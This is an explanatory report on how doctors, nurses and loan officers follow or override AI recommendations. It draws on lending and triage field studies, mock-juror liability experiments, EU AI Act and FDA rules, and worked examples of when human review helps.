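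How often staff should reject the software's advice also depends on whether it tends to overestimate or underestimate urgency. Hong and colleagues found that generative AI tends to over-triage, so nurses who follow it too readily would mostly give beds to people who could wait. Under-triage rates for AI tools in primary care range from 2% to 17%, according to *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, but the lowest figure may be lower because it counted only potentially harmful errors.

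Researchers who test safeguards have started to consider whether errors overstate or understate risk. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) simulated emergency triage with a second model that hides advice likely to be wrong. In one version, the simulated clinicians changed a patient's triage level only when the AI predicted a worse outcome than they had. That rule was an assumption, and real nurses may behave differently. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an experiment on hiding unreliable predictions, found that doing so reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives. In triage, a false negative means a sick patient is sent to wait, so a safeguard could do more harm than good even if it prevents more errors than it causes.

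## What happens when loan officers decide with an AI recommendation in front of them?

A loan officer who overrides an algorithm adds value only if her decisions are better than the algorithm's. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared a car-lending algorithm with human underwriters, the staff who decide whether to make a loan and on what terms. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

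### What an algorithm achieves alone

The experiment took place at one of the ten largest American car lenders, which buys loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. From 2013, the lender randomly assigned each application to the algorithm or a human underwriter, with equal chances. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. The algorithm decided without human involvement, so the experiment compared its decisions with the underwriters' and did not test how people use advice.

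The human underwriters' loans earned an average profit of 26.4% of the amount lent, and the algorithm's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more. The algorithm charged 0.44 points more interest, yet its borrowers were 1.6 points less likely to default. Jansen and colleagues describe it as an equation fitted to predict default, which is a simple tool by current standards. The human underwriters used written guidelines to place each borrower in a risk tier, and everyone in a tier got the same interest rate. Some of the algorithm's advantage may therefore come from setting interest rates more finely rather than from judging borrowers better.

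The gap was largest for loans just under 125% of the car's value. Above that line, the lender restricted loans to risky borrowers and required a higher interest rate, which made its offer less likely to win when a dealer collected bids from several lenders. According to Indarte's (2021) discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, underwriters earned an average of about $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. They therefore had a reason to offer risky borrowers loans just below the line, and the borrowers they accepted there had lower credit scores and more past bankruptcies. In that band, the algorithm's profit was 7.5 points higher than the underwriters', and its default rate after three years was about 8 points lower.

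The other large gap was on complex loans, which Jansen and colleagues define as those whose outcome is hardest to predict. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The algorithm's advantage was about 4.2 points for borrowers with both low credit scores and high debts relative to income, compared with 1.8 points for everyone else. The researchers attribute this difference to people's limited capacity to analyse complicated cases. Indarte asks whether complex loans might also be easier to manipulate, in which case both gaps could have the same cause.

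The algorithm's advantage may also depend on a stable economy. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) studied American car loans before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Lenders often switch from human to automated underwriting at a particular credit score, so the paper compared loans just above and just below those scores, where borrowers are otherwise similar. The two kinds of loan performed about equally well before the pandemic, but the automated loans defaulted more often after it began.

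Human underwriters reacted to the pandemic by making smaller and shorter loans. They could foresee layoffs in restaurants or hotels, for instance, while the models were trained only on data from earlier years. But lenders also raised interest rates on automated loans, and the higher payments could explain some of the extra defaults.

### A slider for adjusting the machine's advice

*Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) tested the effect of giving lenders more freedom to depart from a model's recommendations. The 428 lenders were trade creditors rather than banks, meaning companies that supply goods to other businesses and let them pay later. All used Credit2B, a platform where a neural network predicts whether each customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, too many to assess by hand every month.

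At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got a slider that showed the recommended limit and let them move it up or down. The platform told them to use it to add their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommendation. They could still depart from it, but many needed a manager's approval or had to justify their decision with the platform's report. The experiment therefore compared suppliers who had more discretion with suppliers who had less, rather than people with a machine.

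Suppliers with the slider departed further from the recommendations. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more among their customers than among the other suppliers' customers. These suppliers did not lend more in total, but made many small cuts and a few large increases, which suggests that they mostly used the slider to lend more to customers they thought the model had underrated.

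The improvement came only from privately owned companies with no social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private companies that used Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn, the slider made no detectable difference. Costello and colleagues conclude that modern models already capture much of what lenders used to learn through personal relationships, and that human discretion now helps only with borrowers about whom the least information is available.

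The slider made late payment worse among customers that several suppliers were competing to serve. But total orders grew 68% more among suppliers with the slider, so some may have knowingly accepted slow payers to sell more. The model predicted only payment, so an override that looks like a mistake by that measure may still have been good for the business. The researchers had no sales figures for individual customers, so they could not check whether the risky customers placed the extra orders.

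Another possibility is that the slider simply drew suppliers' attention to the credit limit and prompted them to think about it. Sutherland, in *Technology is changing lending*, points out that suppliers departed from the model most for newer customers, whom they had had the least time to get to know. Costello and colleagues had already argued that suppliers investigate new customers thoroughly, just when the model has the shortest payment history to work with. Both explanations fit the results. The platform did not save the slider's movements, so the researchers had to infer them from what customers owed. Costello sits on the platform's advisory board.

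### Disagreeing at the right time

If discretion helps only in some cases, an officer needs a way to recognise those cases. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The evaluators saw either limited or rich information about the applicant, with or without the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

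Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate, and that the gain came from a small set of cases in which evaluators corrected its errors. Showing evaluators the reasons made their overrides more selective and more likely to be right, without making them disagree much more often. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too much.

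Overriding an algorithm more often can help at first and then do harm. Suppose an algorithm is right about 90 of 100 applications, and a loan officer disagrees with it on 15 of them. She is right about four of her five strongest objections, but only three of the other ten. If she acts on the strongest five, she corrects four errors and introduces one, for a total of 93 correct decisions. If she acts on all 15, she corrects seven errors and introduces eight, for a total of 89, one fewer than the algorithm alone.

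The best signal for an override was what Wang and colleagues call self-contradiction, when the algorithm's stated reasons do not fit together. An algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant while listing a steady income and a clean repayment record among its main reasons. An officer who notices this learns that the algorithm may be unreliable in this case, which is just as useful as learning something new about the applicant. When evaluators merely judged applications differently from the algorithm, they disagreed with it more often, but their decisions did not improve.

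Lu also reports that evaluators and the algorithm together wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers, without approving significantly more bad ones.

### What officers added and lost at a Chinese lender

The most detailed evidence on how officers use AI advice in everyday work comes from a company in Zhejiang province that lends to small-business owners. It relied on human experts until 2020 and then on AI alone until mid-2023. It brought people back partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer offset high risk by charging more, and partly because it wanted new kinds of customers whom data alone might not describe well.

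The AI now analyses more than 20,000 variables about each applicant. It recommends approval or denial, along with a loan amount, an interest rate and a term. The system then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who helped fill in the form. The officer makes the final decision and records the reasons.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, compared the final terms of 18,490 loans, approved by 24 officers in 2024, with what the AI had recommended:

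| Average | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit per loan | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The officers were far more generous than the AI. About 61% of the loans went to people the AI had advised rejecting. The officers' changes raised profit by an estimated 1,040 yuan per loan, or 9%, but the results varied widely, and in about 43% of cases the changes reduced profit.

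The average gain is less certain than it appears in the table, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had followed the AI. Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have drawn less money under the AI's lower limits and repaid just as reliably. Where the AI had advised rejection, they assumed that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the average interest rate, but they based the repayments on what the actual borrower did, so their estimate leaves out any benefit from avoiding a bad borrower.

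This matters less here than elsewhere, because nearly all the company's borrowers eventually repay. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company's collectors may put pressure on a borrower through relatives and business associates. When almost everyone repays, larger loans are usually more profitable. The difference in profit came mainly from loan size, so an AI with higher limits might have produced much of the gain without any officers. The profit figures also leave out the officers' pay.

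The study gives better evidence about when officers help. Soft information is what an officer learns from conversation and personal judgement, such as whether an explanation is believable. It is hard to turn into data, whereas hard information, such as income or a credit record, is easy to put into a model. Researchers usually have to guess at officers' soft information from indirect signs, such as how far away the borrower lives. Chen and colleagues could read the officers' written comments, and used a language model to sort them by topic.

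The table below shows how the officers' contribution to profit varied by circumstance, converted to yuan per 10,000 yuan lent. The average contribution was 21 yuan.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support for the borrower | 13% | +46 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +44 |
| Long comment on any subject | 25% | +37 |
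| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +22 |
| Comment discusses the business's prospects | 14% | +22 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 26% | −23 |
| Officer approved the loan around a public holiday | 5% | −38 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already analysed | 18% | −48 |
| Employee handling the application was in a remote area | 13% | −60 |
| Officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues | 41% | −70 |
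| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | 5% | −100 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38% | −147 |

The first five rows show the value of soft information. One officer noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another accepted that a borrower's debt had risen because of home renovations that had since finished. A model's data might include only a lawsuit or the extra debt, while an officer can ask about it.

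Officers contributed much less on loans to people from their hometowns, even though personal ties could in principle also help, since an officer may know more about these borrowers. The officers were probably more lenient with them. Pressure to approve loans also lowered the contribution of officers who had fallen behind, whose progress the company displayed with everyone else's on a large screen in the meeting room.

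Chen and colleagues interpret two of the negative results as algorithm aversion. The first involves borrowers who owe money to several lenders. These cases are complicated, so the AI should have its greatest advantage there, and officers who adjust its advice as freely as usual may be giving it too little weight. One officer told the researchers that people with ten years' experience had "better judgement than the model". But whether a borrower has several lenders doesn't show what the officer thinks of the AI. The same result would appear if officers trusted the AI completely but were bad at complicated cases, as the car lender's underwriters seem to have been. The second result involves officers who asked to see financial statements again. They may have distrusted the AI or noticed something odd. This result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers considered all the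 circumstances together.

The evidence on fatigue is also indirect. Officers contributed less during the two busiest hours of the day and around holidays, but the researchers did not measure how tired the officers were.

In July 2024, the company began giving default rates the same weight as the number of approvals when it evaluated officers. It had not formally counted loan quality before. After the change, soft information became more valuable, and the losses linked to hometown ties and remote areas were no longer detectable, but the losses that the researchers attribute to algorithm aversion and fatigue grew. Officers held accountable for bad loans may study applicants more carefully, but they may also rely more on their own judgement where the AI's is better. Because the whole company changed at once, other events in the second half of 2024 could have contributed to these results.

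### Following a discriminatory AI

Banks also expect their staff to catch unfair recommendations. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested this expectation with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. As would-be borrowers, they received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and could return any amount. As would-be employees, they added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

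Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how much the chosen borrower returned, or how many sums the chosen employee got right.

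The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but they did not follow either closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the advice. Most would have earned significantly more by always accepting the AI's choice, whichever version they had. Because they rarely did, they earned no more with an AI than without one.

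Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Yet weak reliance on the AI did not prevent discrimination. The professionals tended to favour women when they had no AI. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. A small influence in the same direction across thousands of decisions can change who gets a loan, even if every officer feels free to disagree.

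The professionals had little reason to resist. They earned more by picking applicants who performed well, and the generic models were more accurate than the fair ones on the data used to develop them (about 92% compared with 85%). In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Telling loan officers to "use your judgement" is therefore a weak safeguard if the bank rewards only repayment.

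### When an override helps

Human underwriters did worst on the car lender's most complex loans, where the facts were on file but hard to combine. Suppliers' discretion helped most with the customers about whom least was known, where facts were missing. That difference explains the apparent conflict between the two results. An algorithm can combine a low credit score, a high debt and an old bankruptcy better than a person can. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied small-business loan officers and could see all the recorded information they had. According to Chen and colleagues, he found that officers used fewer of the recorded facts than a machine-learning model, combined them in simpler ways and gave too much weight to the most striking ones.

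An officer is more useful when she learns a relevant fact that is not in the file, such as that a family will help with repayments, that a lawsuit is about to end or that a pandemic is closing her customers' businesses. In the discrimination experiment, the professionals had no information about applicants beyond what the generic AI had, and on average their overrides cost them money. Similarly, in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, the loan specialists' own reading of the applications added nothing to the AI's score.

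An officer needs stronger extra information to override the model when its score is further from the threshold. Take the bank that should lend only when the chance of repayment is above 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the model gives an applicant a 74% chance, the odds are about 2.85 to 1. To justify approval, the officer's new information must be at least 1.4 times as common among applicants with that score who repay as among those who default. A credible promise of help from a relative might easily meet that standard. If the model gives a 40% chance, the odds are 2 to 3, so the information must be at least six times as common among those who repay, and few impressions from a half-hour meeting are that strong.

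The officer must also be willing to use her knowledge in the lender's interest. The car underwriters probably understood that borrowers just below the 125% line were risky, but they wanted to win the contract. An officer from the borrower's hometown may know how bad his business is and approve him anyway. Neither has misjudged the AI, so training them to trust it would not solve the problem.

### The applicants who disappear from the data

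The three field studies of real lenders' decisions, at the car lender, the trade-credit platform and the Chinese company, provide much less information about rejected applicants than about borrowers. The car lender's results come from the roughly 7% of applications that ended in a loan. Indarte notes that data on rejected applicants would have helped confirm that the lender assigned applications at random. An algorithm can also achieve a low default rate by rejecting people who would have repaid, and a comparison of profit per loan leaves out the profit the lender would have made on them.

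Costello and colleagues could not observe when credit was refused either. As a check, they counted a customer who disappeared from a supplier's records as rejected, although some of those customers may not have ordered anything that month.

In the Chinese study, privacy law prevented the company from keeping data on rejected applicants. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not affect their comparison, because the company told them that officers rarely reject anyone the AI has approved. The missing applicants are therefore mostly people whom both the officer and the AI turned down, so the officer's review did not change the outcome for them.

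That argument works for measuring what officers add to the AI, but not for measuring how much they rely on it, because the data leave out every case in which an officer accepted a wrong recommendation to deny a loan. The override rate is also unknown. About 11,300 of the loans in the sample went against the AI's advice. That would be 75% of its denials if it had recommended denying 15,000 comparable applications, but only 11% if it had recommended denying 100,000. The same data could therefore come from officers who pay the AI little attention or from officers who nearly always defer to it.

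Gaudeul and colleagues avoided the problem because every applicant in their experiment played the lending game, including those the professionals later passed over. But the applicants were deciding how much of a few euros to return, which is a poor guide to whether someone will repay a business loan.

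## Do law and liability push experts to follow the AI or to resist it?

The threat of a lawsuit gives doctors a reason to follow AI advice, especially when the AI flags a problem or recommends the usual treatment. Regulators, however, mostly want a human who can question the AI and overrule it.

Suppose a doctor thinks an AI's recommendation has a 45% chance of being right. If she follows it and it is wrong, her hospital will treat the error as bad luck, and she will receive 1 unit of blame. If she rejects it and it was right, a lawyer will ask why she ignored the warning, and she will receive 2 units. Her expected blame is 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 if she follows the advice and 0.45 × 2 = 0.90 if she rejects it. To protect herself, she should follow the advice even though she believes it is probably wrong. With these penalties, she should follow any advice that she thinks has more than a one-in-three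 chance of being right.

The expert gives the AI's advice the weight it deserves, so her over-reliance would not come from automation bias. Teaching her about the AI's weaknesses would not solve the problem.

### What mock jurors decided

An Axios article, Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026), drew attention to this incentive in November 2026. It centres on a study that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung abnormality. The researchers randomly varied what the jurors learned about an AI. In the brain-bleed case, they decided as follows:

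| What the jurors learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about an AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and a stated share of its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

The share of people siding with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher when the doctor contradicted a correct AI than when no AI was used. It was only about 6 points lower when the doctor agreed with a mistaken AI, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size. In the lung case, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

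Jurors were more lenient when they knew how often the AI made mistakes. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise assume AI gets everything right. Jurors might judge a radiologist just as harshly for ignoring a correct warning from a colleague, but none of the study's five conditions tested that.

These cases all involve a missed finding. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm usually orders another scan, which costs money and worries the patient but is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit. If she accepts a false all-clear, she may well be sued, and half of the mock jurors sided against her even though the AI had missed the finding too. Fear of a lawsuit should therefore make radiologists quick to accept an AI's alarms, but not its all-clears. Bernstein told Axios that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine.

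Hospitals may be able to reduce the penalty by changing when the radiologist sees the AI's result. Bernstein's group tested this in a 2026 study in *Nature Health*, which Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* summarises. All 282 mock jurors read that an AI had flagged the brain bleed and the radiologist had still missed it. Nearly 75% said he had failed in his duty of care when he had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when he had looked both before and after seeing the AI's result. The error was the same, but the extra reading seems to have made him look more careful. It would also take time that many radiologists don't have.

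### When the AI recommends an unusual treatment

Jurors also care whether a doctor did what other doctors normally do. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had about 2,000 American adults judge a doctor treating ovarian cancer. In different versions of the case, an AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

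Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts instead of juries.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
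| Accepted standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

All four groups judged the doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. But Tacconelli and colleagues found no significant difference between accepting and rejecting unusual advice in any of their three samples. This second finding is the main evidence against a general penalty for disagreeing with AI.

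The pattern makes sense if the AI's support and normal practice each offer some protection. Among the Americans in 2023, the AI's support added 0.42 points to the rating of either dose, and giving the standard dose added 0.29. A doctor who rejects standard advice loses both, while one who rejects unusual advice loses the AI's support but gains the protection of normal practice, which largely offsets the loss.

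The AI's support had added 1.22 points in 2020. People may have become less impressed by AI since then, but the difference could also come from the samples, because nearly half of the Americans in the later experiment either did not finish or failed the attention checks.

Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and then deliberate. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, and Bettelheim reports that few legal precedents involve AI. The experiments also didn't measure doctors' behavior, so they cannot show how many doctors would change their decisions to avoid blame.

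Some doctors expect blame whether they follow the AI or not. In interviews reported in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians worried about the legal risk of departing from an AI's recommendation, but one also said that a psychiatrist who trusted the AI would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, according to Bettelheim. A shield that covered only errors made by following the AI would leave doctors liable for wrongly rejecting its advice, which would give them even more reason to follow it.

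### The EU's duty to be aware of automation bias

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and "remain aware" of automation bias, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). They point out that it requires awareness of automation bias but not a reduction in it, so a provider might think a warning in the manual is enough. The provider also controls only some of the causes, because the hospital or bank that uses the system decides how many cases each person reviews and how much time they have. A separate article of the Act requires these organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority,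 but does not mention automation bias.

The available evidence suggests that awareness does little to reduce over-reliance. In Skitka's flying experiment, teaching students about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed but not the number of events they missed. In the experiment with 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals, people followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one despite an explicit warning.

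The requirement would also be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single bad decision can't prove automation bias, and that the right answer is often in dispute. They also warn that providers may have an incentive to encourage too many overrides, because the law doesn't mention errors in the opposite direction, such as algorithm aversion. Those overrides could harm people whose cases the AI had judged correctly.

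None of this applies yet to lenders or hospitals. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include scoring people's creditworthiness.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

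Annex III also lists the triage of emergency patients. Triage software can be a medical device too, so the date may depend on the product.

### When a lender relies too heavily on a score

EU data-protection law already restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", with exceptions such as the person's consent. A lender might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee confirm each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) explains that adding a person does not change the legal position if the decision still "draws strongly" on the automated output.

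An officer who often agrees with a score has not necessarily copied it, so it is difficult to establish how strongly she relies on it. A bank could encourage its officers to disagree more often to prove their independence, but this would make its decisions worse if the score was usually right. Laux and Ruschemeier add that a bank could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making what data-protection law counts as automated decisions.

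American law emphasizes the reasons for a decision more than who makes it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that rejects an applicant must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision.

This affects overrides unequally. An officer who rejects someone the model would have approved needs more than a bad feeling, because she must be able to put her reason in writing, but she owes the applicant no such explanation if she approves someone the model would have rejected. If she follows the model's advice to reject someone, she can pass on the reasons for the model's recommendation, if the lender can work them out.

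EU law also gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. According to Züger and colleagues, the court ruled in a later case, C-203/22, that companies must explain which personal data they used and how, in terms the person can understand.

### Lists, single answers and scores under American medical rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless it meets four conditions that Congress set in 2016, which the law firm Cooley summarises in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Broadly, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

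In 2022, the FDA interpreted the condition about supporting decisions to mean that exempt software had to offer more than one option. New guidance in January 2026 relaxed this rule but kept the distinction:

| What the software shows | Position since January 2026 |
|---|---|
| A list of options, ranked or unranked | Can be exempt if it meets the other conditions |
| A single recommendation | Still a device, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
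| A risk score | No blanket ban; the FDA will not enforce the rules against some examples, such as certain scores for cardiovascular risk |
| Advice that needs an immediate response | A device |

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) confirms the policy on single recommendations. Medmarc, an insurer, notes in *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* that software giving such recommendations technically remains a regulated product. The change makes little difference to AI that analyses images, such as mammograms, or to triage advice that a nurse must act on at once.

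The guidance assumes that a doctor who sees several options is more likely to think for herself. The exception for single recommendations assumes that someone can tell in advance when only one option is appropriate. If the software wrongly rules out every alternative, nothing on the screen will prompt the doctor to reconsider.

Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. That citation is weak, but recent evidence supports the concern. In the 2026 British mammography experiment, experienced readers caught far fewer of the cancers that a commercial AI had missed.

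### What credit reviewers say they do

Züger and colleagues interviewed 19 experts on German consumer lending, 10 of whom worked for lenders. The lenders' systems used fixed rules, not machine learning, and showed staff the result as a traffic light. Green meant they should generally approve the loan, and red meant they should reject it. Yellow meant the rules did not produce a decision, so a risk analyst reviewed the application and made a largely independent one.

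Staff could also override the system or bypass it. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. He had plenty of money to cover the gap, but the system recorded him as having no income. Another bank employee recalled a colleague processing a mortgage by hand for parents on parental leave. In both cases, the system could not properly account for a fact that a person could easily understand.

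The same freedom let staff make decisions for poor reasons. An adviser complained that colleagues would reject a sound business because another company in its sector had once defaulted. A researcher described a lender that would refuse a loan if an employee had a bad gut feeling, even when everything else looked good.

Many staff misunderstood the system they were supposed to check. Some who used it every day called it AI, although managers explained that it only applied rules. Züger and colleagues also suggest that employees who fear serious consequences for a wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the recommendation. The incentive is the same as in the malpractice experiments, except that an employer assigns the blame instead of a jury.

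The interviews show how staff describe their work, and staff may overstate their independence. The researchers did not count overrides or check whether the loans were repaid, so they cannot say how often staff simply accepted a red or green light.

### Should the law require human review?

Unlike a model, a reviewer can hear about a severance payment, notice that a patient is grey and sweating, or explain a decision to the person it affects. Some reviewers also improve on the AI overall, as the nurses who usually agreed with the Yale triage tool seem to have done.

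But requiring someone to review every recommendation can make decisions worse. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, clinicians rejected 50% of the wrong recommendations and 16% of the right ones. Suppose reviewers who reject recommendations at the same rates check 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations from an AI that is right 90% of the time. They will correct 50 of its 100 errors but overturn 144 of its 900 right answers, so accuracy will fall from 90% to about 81%. At those rates, review reduces the number of errors only if the AI is wrong in more than about a quarter of cases. The result would change if the reviewers were better, or if the errors they corrected were much more serious than the ones they added.

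*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites a stronger objection from Green, who argued in 2022 that people cannot perform the oversight that policies expect of them. He said that requiring it makes faulty government algorithms seem legitimate without fixing them, and that institutions should take over the main responsibility for oversight. The paper also discusses the "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A reviewer with 45 seconds per case and no authority to reject the AI's advice would fit that description.

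Züger and colleagues propose matching the amount of human involvement to the risk, instead of requiring the same review everywhere. They recommend that the system refer a case to a person when it is uncertain, as the yellow light does, and that staff be able to make exceptions for unusual cases. Reviewers would then spend their time where they are most likely to improve the decision. This approach will miss cases in which the system is confident and wrong, so an applicant with a red light would still need a way to reach someone who can look again.

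To find out whether its reviewers help, a bank or hospital could mix old cases with known outcomes into their work, some with correct AI advice and some with incorrect advice. It could then count the errors they caught and the correct advice they overturned. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard" for addressing automation bias, but they doubt that European lawmakers would require such costly testing for every high-risk system.

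## How could a yes-or-no answer lead to better decisions than an exact score?

A yes-or-no answer carries less information than the score behind it. A perfect reasoner could always ignore the extra detail in the score, so she would never decide better with only the yes-or-no answer. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that a lender should show a loan officer the exact score if she weighs evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

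That proof doesn't cover people who weigh evidence badly. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split the effect of AI advice into two parts:

benefit of the advice = value of its new information − cost of using it badly

Advice would never make a perfect reasoner's decisions worse, and she would gain at least as much from an exact score as from a yes-or-no answer. Real experts fall short of what she would achieve with the same advice. Replacing the score with a yes-or-no answer therefore leads to better decisions only if it reduces this shortfall by more than it reduces the perfect reasoner's gain.

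### A loan officer who averages

Suppose that approving a bad loan and refusing a good one are equally costly, so an officer should approve anyone who is more likely than not to repay. The AI's scores are calibrated. Its only scores above 50% are 60% and 90%, which are equally common. The officer forms her own estimate from the application and averages it with the AI's score. This is a mistake, because the AI's score already reflects everything she noticed. She should approve everyone who scores 60% or 90%.

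If her screen shows only "above 50%", she knows that such applicants score 75% on average, and she averages her own estimate with that.

| Her own estimate | AI's score | Exact score shown | "Above 50%" shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 60% | 47.5%, refuses | 55%, approves |
| 35% | 90% | 62.5%, approves | 55%, approves |
| 20% | 60% | 40%, refuses | 47.5%, refuses |
| 20% | 90% | 55%, approves | 47.5%, refuses |

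The yes-or-no answer corrects her decision in the top row but makes it wrong in the bottom row. Because it groups applicants at 60% with applicants at 90%, it makes those at 60% look better and those at 90% look worse. More generally, it improves her decisions on applicants at 60% when her own estimate is between 25% and 40%, and worsens her decisions on applicants at 90% when her estimate is between 10% and 25%.

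If 100 applicants each have a 60% chance of repaying, 60 will repay and 40 will not, so approving them all instead of refusing them adds 20 correct decisions. Refusing 100 applicants who each have a 90% chance of repaying, instead of approving them, removes 80 correct decisions, four times as many as the first choice adds.

The yes-or-no answer can still lead to better decisions overall, because an applicant who scores 90% will seldom look terrible to an officer reading the same facts. Suppose she places 30 of every 100 applicants who score 60% in the range where the yes-or-no answer helps her, and five of every 100 who score 90% in the range where it hurts her. Over those 200 applicants, she can expect six more correct decisions in the first group and four fewer in the second, a net gain of two. If she placed ten of the applicants who score 90% in the range where it hurts her, she could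 expect eight fewer correct decisions in that group and would do better with the exact score.

### Which cases change

Dreyfuss and Hoong describe the officer's behaviour with a decision boundary, which is the lowest estimate of her own at which she will approve an applicant with a given AI score. The boundary falls as the score rises. In the example, she approves an applicant with an AI score of 60% if her own estimate is above 40%, and one with a score of 90% if her estimate is above 10%. A Bayesian in her position would approve both applicants regardless of her own estimate. Cases between the officer's boundary and the Bayesian's form the "disagreement regions", where the two have the same evidence but make different decisions.

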